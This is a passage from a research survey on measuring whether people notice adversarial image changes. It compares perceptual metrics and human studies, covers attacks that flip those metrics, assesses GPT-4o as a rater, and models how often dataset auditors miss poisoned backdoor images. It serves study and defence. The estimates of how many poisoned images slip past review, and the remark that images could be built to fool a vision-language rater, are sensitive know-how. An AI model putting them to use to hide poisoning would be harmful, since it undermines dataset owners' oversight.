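Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to train classifiers to withstand every image change that people would miss. No formula describes that set of changes, so they approximated it with a limit on LPIPS. They used Mechanical Turk to check whether LPIPS gives similar scores to equally visible changes. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of photographs, covering 21 combinations of attack and strength. The table gives the share of pairs that participants called "different".

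| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise limited by $\ell_\infty$ | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Noise limited by $\ell_2$ | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to the JPEG-compressed image | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, limited by LPIPS | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, limited by LPIPS | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Participants called identical pairs "different" only 4.1% of the time, so they were paying attention. LPIPS followed the percentages in the table more closely than $\ell_2$ or SSIM did, with a correlation of 0.94. It did better than $\ell_2$ even when its network had random, untrained weights. The 21 results come from seven attacks at three strengths each, so they aren't independent. If they were, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.86 to 0.98. Counting each attack as a single result would drop the lower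 end to 0.64.

The answers also suggest that limiting LPIPS helps hide an attack. At their strongest settings, PPGD fooled its classifier 92% of the time and people noticed it in 25% of pairs, while $\ell_2$ noise fooled its classifier 89% of the time and people noticed it in 51% of pairs. The comparison isn't exact, because each attack faced a classifier trained to resist that kind of attack.

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) used far fewer people but controlled the viewing conditions much more tightly. The researchers altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six noise attacks at five strengths each, which gave 360 images. Eighteen people viewed them in a laboratory with grey walls and controlled lighting, at a fixed distance from the screen. They always saw the original on the left, and rated the altered image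 from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The researchers then compared the average ratings with 15 quality metrics and three pixel norms.

The metric MAD, which treats faint and obvious distortions differently, had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, 0.973. PSNR reached 0.958 and SSIM 0.939. Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that quality metrics should replace them. Their results support this for $\ell_\infty$, which had a rank correlation of only 0.645. But $\ell_2$ beat 13 of the 15 metrics. It had the same rank correlation as PSNR, as it must when all the images have the same size.

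### Why the agreement was so high

Both studies tested every attack at several strengths, which raises the correlation for almost any metric. The rating scale used by Fezza and colleagues raises it further, because only the step from 5 to 4 reflects whether people see the change at all, while the lower steps reflect how much it bothers them. Much of a metric's correlation can therefore come from correctly ordering images that everyone can see are altered.

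Participants in both studies could compare the altered image with its original, as the metrics do. Liu et al. and Fazlija et al. found much weaker agreement when people judged images without the originals.

Both studies also tested changes that suit similarity metrics. Neither included patches or regenerated images, and people noticed the change less than 20% of the time in 12 of the 21 conditions that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. Small changes leave the content of a photograph intact, so an image close to the original will usually look normal too.

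The best metric depends on the attacks. LPIPS did better than $\ell_2$ in a study that included warping and recolouring, but $\ell_2$ did slightly better in Liu and colleagues' side-by-side questionnaire, which included patches. MAD did best in the laboratory, but when Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 metrics with ratings of single images, it didn't come first for any of their six attacks.

Even scores from the same metric may not be comparable across papers. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the trained weights in LPIPS and take the square root of the usual sum. A score of 0.5 in their version would be 0.25 without the square root, so a visibility threshold from one paper can be badly wrong in another.

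### When an attack optimises the metric

All of these correlations come from images that mostly weren't optimised for the metric being tested. When an attack is optimised for a metric, a good score partly reflects that optimisation. For example, Hameed and György used SSIM to limit their attacks, so a high SSIM for their images is not independent evidence that people would miss the changes.

Choosing the best-scoring image from a set of ordinary candidates is fairly harmless if the metric is good. Suppose that scores and visibility follow bell curves with a linear relationship and a correlation of $\rho$. An image whose score is $k$ standard deviations better than average will then, on average, be less visible than the others by

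$$\rho\,k \text{ standard deviations}.$$

For an image 3 standard deviations better than average, this is 2.8 when $\rho$ is 0.94, so nearly all of the improvement is real, but it is only 0.3 when $\rho$ is 0.1.

An optimising attack keeps changing the image in whatever way improves the score, and can end up with images unlike any used to measure $\rho$. The correlation may be much lower for those images, and finding out how much lower would require another human study.

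Two attacks with the same LPIPS limit can differ widely in how often people notice them. When Laidlaw and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, people noticed PPGD in 9% of pairs and LPA in 27%. Subtracting the 4.1% of identical pairs that people called "different" leaves about 5 and 23 percentage points. Part of the gap may arise because LPA used more of the permitted distance. Still, the limit alone would not have shown that LPA was easier to notice.

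### Changing a score without a visible change

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily tiny changes to an image can alter a metric's result. Each set of images contained a reference and two distorted versions of it. People in an earlier experiment had chosen the version closer to the reference, and Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 sets on which everyone had agreed. They then made small changes to the closer version until the metric scored it as the more distant one, which they call a flip.

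The table gives each metric's accuracy before the changes and the share of its correct results that flipped. "Faint noise" changed pixel values by at most about 4 levels out of 255. For the last column, Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered images to flip the AlexNet version of LPIPS, using a slight warp plus noise, and then tested other metrics on the same images.

| Metric | Accuracy before | Flipped by faint noise | Flipped by one changed pixel | Flipped by images made against LPIPS (AlexNet) |
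|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 79.7% | 24% | 43% | 9% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% | 16% |
| WaDIQaM | 83.3% | nearly 100% | 31% | 7% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% | – |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% | 28% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% | 21% |

LPIPS matched people's choices much better than $\ell_2$ or SSIM, but faint noise flipped its results more often. Accuracy on ordinary images therefore doesn't guarantee that a metric will resist manipulation. DISTS, another metric based on a neural network, was highly accurate and resisted faint noise well, but changing a single pixel flipped two-thirds of its results.

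Ghildyal and Liu checked that the changes were invisible by measuring pixel errors and looking at the images, without a user study. This is probably good enough for the noise. The images that flipped LPIPS (AlexNet) had an average PSNR of 46.8 dB, while participants in the study by Sen and colleagues first noticed noise on the panda photograph at about 36 dB. The check is less convincing for the single-pixel changes, because the images were only 64 by 64 pixels and one pixel of a very different colour can stand out on a plain background.

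These flips are also the less dangerous kind of error for a test of stealth. Ghildyal and Liu increased the distance the metric assigned to images while people saw no difference, which would lead a researcher to reject a stealthy image. A false claim of stealth would instead require a visible change that the metric scores as small. The experiment shows that metric scores can disagree with what people see, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could produce this more harmful error.

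### Separate metrics and hardened metrics

A simple precaution is to evaluate an attack with a metric that wasn't used to make it. The last column of the table shows that this helps, though how much depends on the metric. Images made against one version of LPIPS flipped 28% of another version's results but only 9% of $\ell_2$'s. Closely related metrics can have the same weaknesses, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

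Researchers have also tried to make the metrics harder to fool. E-LPIPS averages LPIPS over many randomly transformed copies of the images, so a change has to affect the score on most copies to move the average much. ST-LPIPS, by Ghildyal and Liu, alters the network so that small shifts of the image affect the score less. R-LPIPS, from 2023, trains the network on adversarial images, much as researchers train classifiers to resist attacks.

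The results for E-LPIPS and ST-LPIPS were mixed. Images made against LPIPS (AlexNet) flipped only 8% of ST-LPIPS's results with the same network, but 26% of E-LPIPS's. When Ghildyal and Liu used the warp without the noise, they flipped 21% of E-LPIPS's results and only 6% of those of the unhardened VGG version of LPIPS. The 8% may understate ST-LPIPS's vulnerability, because the images weren't made against it. WaDIQaM had a rate of only 7% in the same test, but nearly all of its results flipped when faint noise targeted it directly.

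A hardened metric makes it harder to get a good score through tiny, meaningless changes. But it still compares an image with its original, so it doesn't measure whether the image looks normal to an auditor who judges it by itself.

### GPT-4o as a rater

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it can answer the same question as a participant without seeing the original image. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They turned their instructions for participants into a prompt and asked for a rating from −2 to 2. GPT-4o rated all 2,966 untouched photographs and all 6,924 successful altered images, each in a separate request.

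GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the untouched photographs a positive rating. The table shows how often it gave altered images a negative rating. The table also shows the gap between its average ratings of untouched and altered images, alongside the same gap for human raters.

| Attack | Altered images that GPT-4o flagged | GPT-4o's gap | Human gap | Human gap divided by GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
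| ACA | 61.4% | 2.44 | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| SemanticAdv | 89.1% | 2.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 3.22 | 2.59 | 0.81 |
| NCF | 94.7% | 3.31 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | 3.32 | 2.39 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o could tell AdvPP images from untouched photographs about as well as people could, but its threshold for flagging an image was higher. It flagged only 29.5% of the AdvPP images and gave them an average rating of +0.50, while people's average was −0.52. It also rated untouched photographs higher, at 1.81 on average, compared with between 0.59 and 1.03 for the six groups of people, and it flagged at most 4.2% of them. Those two flagging rates correspond to a $d'$ of at least 1.2. People's ratings of AdvPP imply a $d'$ of roughly 0.9, if they follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.2.

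The gaps account for this difference, and GPT-4o's gaps match the human ones quite well. The two rankings of the attacks by gap have a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.83, which falls just short of significance with only six attacks. The ranking by combined set metrics, by contrast, had a correlation of about −0.75 with the human ranking. The gaps are also similar in size, with the human gap between 72% and 84% of GPT-4o's for every attack.

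Because of this regularity, the average ratio for the other five attacks predicts each attack's human gap to within about 0.25 points, with the largest error for DiffAttack. That is accurate enough to separate AdvPP from NCF, but too imprecise for an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2. The smallest human gap in the data is 1.11 points, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for attacks that people can't notice, which is the range that matters for claims of stealth.

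Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary screen, which fits these results. The averages don't show whether it flags the same images as people do, and its mistakes may have different causes from theirs. Adversarial images are designed to mislead vision models, and a vision-language model contains one, so an attacker could build images to get good ratings from a particular vision-language model. Its ratings would then be no more independent than an optimised LPIPS score. Adversarial effects on its vision model probably don't explain why GPT-4o missed so many AdvPP images, since four ordinary classifiers still labelled at least 85% of them correctly.

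### What newer models change

GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may give quite different ratings. Several recent benchmarks test newer models' vision in general, but not their ability to spot altered images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

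The 73% is a share of the mistakes, and the best models made few mistakes. If the same share applies to those models, perception errors affected only about 1.5% to 3% of their answers. Inconsistency is also less serious for a researcher who averages ratings over thousands of images than for someone who relies on the model to judge a single image. Kelly and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to test a model before using it as a rater, but they don't show that it would be a bad one.

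Errors that many models share are harder to correct. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks and traced 53% of them to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks people find easy. If models share blind spots for altered images too, averaging the ratings of several models won't remove the error, and their agreement could create false confidence.

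To substitute for people, a model has to make roughly the same mistakes they do, and only a comparison with human answers can establish that. Better vision won't necessarily make it a better substitute. A model that can detect faint statistical traces in the pixels would flag images that no human auditor would question, which would make it more useful for finding tampered images but less useful for predicting what people miss.

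### Screening, calibration or a full study

Cost is the main argument for using a model. At 2025 prices, GPT-4o could rate 2,966 images for about $4.90, while a SCOOTER study pays participants about $293 for 5,000 ratings. Each human rating therefore costs about 6 cents, roughly 35 times as much as one from GPT-4o. Rating the untouched photographs as well would double the $4.90, but a researcher would have to pay for that only once, because GPT-4o sees each image separately and the attack images in a study don't affect its ratings of the photographs.

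Metrics and models are good enough to screen out poor settings of an attack before people judge the rest. For this use, the metric should have played no part in making the images, and the settings being compared should produce the same kind of change. A bad score on a full-reference metric is no reason to discard a filtered photograph if the auditor won't have the original.

Calibration combines cheap scores for all images with human ratings for a random sample. Let $\bar h$ be the average human rating in the sample, $\bar m_{\text{sample}}$ and $\bar m_{\text{all}}$ the average scores in the sample and over all images, and $b$ the slope that best predicts ratings from scores. The corrected estimate of the average human rating is

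$$\hat\mu = \bar h + b\,(\bar m_{\text{all}} - \bar m_{\text{sample}}) .$$

The second term corrects for a sample that happens to contain images with unusually good scores. Even a useless metric does little harm, because $b$ is then close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human ratings. But the metric saves little work unless its scores track human ratings image by image. To match the precision of 1,000 images rated by people alone, the sample needs about $1{,}000\,(1-\rho^2)$ images, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and ratings.

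| Correlation across images | Images that people still have to rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 990 |
| 0.46, TOPIQ's best result in SCOOTER | 790 |
| 0.90 | 190 |

This calculation assumes that scoring the remaining images costs almost nothing, and it ignores differences between participants, which no metric can reduce. Given the correlations in SCOOTER, calibration would reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most about a fifth. For now, it is mainly useful for revealing errors, such as GPT-4o judging images to be genuine too often. Each new kind of attack needs its own sample of human ratings, because a correction that works for recoloured images may fail for regenerated ones.

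A paper that claims people won't notice its images needs a full human study, especially when the attack is of a new kind, its makers optimised the score they report, or the auditor wouldn't have the original image. Price is a weak excuse for leaving the study out. ACA takes about 2.5 minutes to alter one image, or about 124 hours on a graphics processor for all 2,966 photographs. At a rental price of $2 an hour, making the images would cost about $250, nearly as much as asking 50 people to look at them.

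## Do study participants behave like real auditors?

In the side-by-side questionnaire of Liu and colleagues, about 90% of the pairs contained an altered image, and in SCOOTER half of the images were altered. An auditor of a real dataset may face tens of thousands of images, with one in a hundred or fewer altered, but may also have tools, labels and colleagues that participants lack. Some of these differences make an auditor more likely than a participant to miss an altered image, and others make an auditor less likely to miss it.

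### People miss more of what they seldom see

Psychologists study how a target's rarity affects detection with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target among other objects. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed people displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

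Professionals also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty of them showed cancer, but the overall share of cancer cases stayed at about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They also flagged fewer of the healthy cases in the clinic (20% against 27%), though this difference was not statistically significant.

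These rates imply that the radiologists' criterion, their cutoff for flagging a case, was 0.44 higher in the clinic. Their $d'$ was also lower there, about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the laboratory, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues acknowledge other differences between the two settings, but doubt that motivation was the cause, since the clinic's patients seemed real.

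Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report them, with an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies found larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

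The effect may be worse for an auditor who has to look for many kinds of tampering. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

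### When rarity matters less

Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When half of the displays contained a tool, people without that key missed 10% of the tools and people with it missed 4%. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, the miss rates were 31% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people often saw the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

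Their further claim that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves is too strong. The remaining rise was not statistically significant, but only ten people had the correction key, and each saw just 20 rare tools. Still, an auditor who can return to an earlier image, as SCOOTER's participants could, should make fewer slips.

In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that auditors rarely get. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes how, without feedback, people sometimes become more suspicious as targets become rarer. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but novices were more willing.

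The informed auditor's task is more like comparing two faces to detect a false identity document than like searching for tools. The evidence is mixed on whether people miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment in which people missed 25% of the mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two other studies that found no significant difference in performance.

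*You shall not pass*, another study of identity checks, found that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer. This supports the idea that Liu and colleagues' participants, who saw few identical pairs, may have been too ready to answer "different". That would have inflated both the 75.9% detection rate and the 5.23% false-alarm rate.

Nobody appears to have tested the low-prevalence effect on adversarial images. One obstacle is cost. If 1% of the images are altered, collecting 500 judgements of altered images takes 50,000 judgements in total, ten times as many as in a SCOOTER experiment. Paying participants at SCOOTER's rates would cost about $2,900.

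The radiologists' results allow a rough estimate of how auditors might perform. With clean examples for reference, Liu and colleagues' participants flagged 62.2% of the altered images and 12.46% of the untouched ones. If their criterion rose by 0.44 and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would flag about 45% and 5.6%, and so miss about 55% of the altered images instead of 38%.

### Most flags would be false

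Rarity also changes what a flag means, even if people judge each image exactly as they did in the study. If a share $\pi$ of the images is altered, the share of flagged images that are truly altered is

$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi) F} ,$$

where $H$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. For an auditor with the originals and 1% of images altered, this is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.759}{0.01 \times 0.759 + 0.99 \times 0.0523} \approx 13\% .$$

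The table applies the rates from the three questionnaires to 60,000 images, of which 600 are altered.

| What the auditor has | Altered images flagged | Altered images missed | Untouched images flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The originals | 455 | 145 | 3,107 | 13% |
| Clean examples | 373 | 227 | 7,401 | 5% |
| Neither | 407 | 193 | 14,078 | 3% |

In the side-by-side questionnaire itself, more than 99% of the "different" answers were correct, simply because so few pairs were identical.

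The figures depend heavily on the images. People flagged fewer than 5.5% of the untouched ImageNet photographs, so their flags would be more reliable there than the averages suggest. Lay viewers were far more suspicious of other everyday pictures in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which asked them to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones in ten categories of legal evidence. They mistook more than 27.5% of the real images in every category for AI-generated ones, and 51.3% of the real receipts. Those viewers were looking for generated images, not adversarial ones, but the results suggest that false alarms could be more common among people who have learned to distrust pictures.

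Whether false flags matter depends on what the dataset's owner does with the flagged images. The owner of a large dataset could delete them all without checking. With clean examples, this would remove about 12% of the untouched images and leave 227 altered ones among 52,226, or 0.43%. That is still above 0.3%, the lower of the two poisoning rates that Tajalli and colleagues commonly used. Catching most of the altered images may therefore not prevent a backdoor.

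### How long an audit takes

Liu and colleagues' participants took a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs. At that speed, checking 60,000 images against their originals would take

$$60{,}000 \times \frac{91}{20} = 273{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 76 \text{ hours} ,$$

or nearly two working weeks for one person. Judging single images at 3.3 seconds each would take 55 hours. The 1.35 million images of ImageNet would take about 1,700 hours side by side.

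These estimates assume people would work as well in the last hour as they did on 20 pairs, which is unlikely. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Study participants have little time for such lapses during a questionnaire that takes a minute and a half.

Real inspection jobs also differ in pace. Fleck and Mitroff cite 3 to 5 seconds per bag for airport screeners, which is about as fast as Liu and colleagues' participants worked. They cite 30 to 90 seconds per X-ray for radiologists, who assess fewer than 100 images a day. An auditor who spent 30 seconds on each image might notice more, but would need 500 hours to check 60,000 images.

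An auditor who only wants to know whether someone has tampered with a dataset can check a random sample. If 1% of the images are altered and the auditor detects 62.2% of those, each inspected image has a 0.622% chance of being both altered and flagged. Inspecting about 480 images then gives a 95% chance of at least one correct flag and takes less than half an hour. For the warping attack WaNet, which people detected only 17.8% of the time, the auditor would need about 1,680 images and an hour and a half.

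The auditor would also flag about 60 untouched images in the smaller sample and 200 in the larger one. The correct flag helps only if something distinguishes it from the false ones, such as a patch that appears in several images.

### Labels, tools and filters

Liu and colleagues' participants saw pictures without labels, but someone reviewing training data usually sees both, and a label that doesn't match its picture can be a clue that something is wrong. Most of the poisoning backdoors in the 20-attack study give the planted pictures false labels, including WaNet, the hardest backdoor for participants to notice.

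People can usually recognise what an altered image shows. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues asked two groups of 300 people to name handwritten digits, using the most heavily altered digits from each of two attacks. Participants still correctly named 94.2% of the digits from one attack and 82.7% from the other, so a false label on such a digit would usually look wrong.

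But a wrong label isn't proof of an attack. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found label errors in 3.3% of the images across ten datasets and in 6% of ImageNet's validation images. If an attacker mislabelled another 1% of the images, only about 14% to 23% of all the wrong labels would be the attacker's. Sorting the images by label can make an attack easier to see. If an attacker relabels 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as cats, the cat folder will hold 5,500 images, 9% of them planted.

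Viewing tools help most with faint noise. An auditor who has the original can subtract it from the suspect image and multiply the result by ten, which turns a change of 8 levels into one of 80. Even the CW attack, which people noticed in only 23.3% of pairs, would then leave a visible pattern. Side-by-side detection rates therefore measure unaided vision and greatly understate what an informed auditor could find. Without the original, zooming in and raising the contrast can still reveal grain in a blue sky, but they also exaggerate harmless camera noise and compression marks.

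An automatic filter can choose which images people inspect. *How one block of trials influences the next* points out that, in medicine, disease is much more common among images that a first screening has marked as suspicious than among all images. If a filter passed on 80% of the altered images and 5% of the untouched ones, 3,450 of the 60,000 images in the earlier example would remain, and 14% of them would be altered. An auditor with clean examples could judge them in just over three hours, and 45% of the flags would be correct instead of 5%.

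However, the filter misses 120 of the 600 altered images, so the auditor never sees them and finds about 299 instead of 373. The estimate is also optimistic, because the untouched images that a filter flags are probably odd ones that people would suspect too. People may also trust the filter too much. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that automated advice helped people find rare mismatches but could bias them.

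### Colleagues and a reason to care

If two auditors with clean examples made independent errors, between them they would flag 86% of the altered images, but also 23% of the untouched ones. If they removed only images that both flagged, they would catch 39% of the altered images and lose 1.6% of the untouched ones.

Errors aren't fully independent, though. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, but people missed some low-contrast targets consistently. A second look should therefore help more with an overlooked patch than with faint noise, where a contrast tool may be more useful. Having two people search together may not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested several remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including a second searcher. Only short bursts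 of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

An auditor usually has more at stake than a volunteer. Rewards can improve the search for rare targets, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity influenced people more than reward did when the two conflicted. The radiologists in the clinic missed 30% of the cancers despite the high stakes.

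People who aren't auditing, such as annotators who happen to come across an altered image, are a different case from auditors. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that viewers who got no warning were no more likely to notice something odd when a video was a deepfake than when it was genuine. When other viewers were told that at least one of five videos was fake, 78.4% still failed to single out the only fake one.

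### Does training help?

General familiarity with manipulated images seems to help people little in detecting them. *Human vs. AI* (2024) reviews earlier studies in which people averaged 49% to 61% accuracy in distinguishing real from AI-generated content, and none found a significant benefit from previous experience. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) cites experiments with generated faces in which accuracy stayed below 65% even after participants learned how to recognise them.

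Long practice at a specific task is more useful. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts had a higher $d'$ than novices whether fractures were rare or common. But professional training may not protect against the effect of rarity, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion shifted.

Knowing the specific trace an attack leaves may matter most for spotting adversarial images. In the *WaNet* paper's test, people who had studied the warp beforehand caught it far more often than Liu and colleagues' students did, so general knowledge of computer science is probably no substitute for knowing what to look for.

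### Rankings hold up better than escape rates

In signal detection theory, a stricter criterion lowers $z(H)$ by the same amount for each attack, so the detection rates change but their order doesn't. The following table applies the radiologists' shift of 0.44 to the questionnaire with clean examples.

| Attack | Detection rate in the study | Detection rate after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 17.8% | 9% |
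| Noise-based evasion attacks, on average | 49.4% | 32% |
| TrojanNN's square patch | 99.1% | 97% |

WaNet's detection rate would halve, while the square would remain obvious. Liu and colleagues' results support this reasoning. People without clean examples flagged untouched images almost twice as often as people with them, yet the two groups' rankings of the attacks had a correlation of 0.97. Large differences between attacks should therefore persist in a real audit, at least if the auditor also judges the images by eye, but differences of a few percentage points may not.

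Labels and tools help auditors against some attacks more than others, so they can change which attacks are easiest to detect. Participants noticed HiddenTrigger, one of the noise backdoors, far more often than WaNet, which warps pictures. But HiddenTrigger plants pictures with correct labels and WaNet plants pictures with false ones, so an auditor who checks labels might find WaNet's first.

The absolute rates are much less reliable. Participants missed 82% of WaNet's images when they had clean examples, but a dataset's reviewers might miss more or fewer. The rarity of altered images and reviewers' fatigue could raise the rate, while labels, filters and knowledge of the attack could lower it. No study has measured the combined effect of these factors. Researchers could do so by following Evans and colleagues' approach and inserting known altered images into a real review at a low rate. Reviewers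 would use their normal labels and tools, and the researchers would remove the images before anyone trained a model on them.
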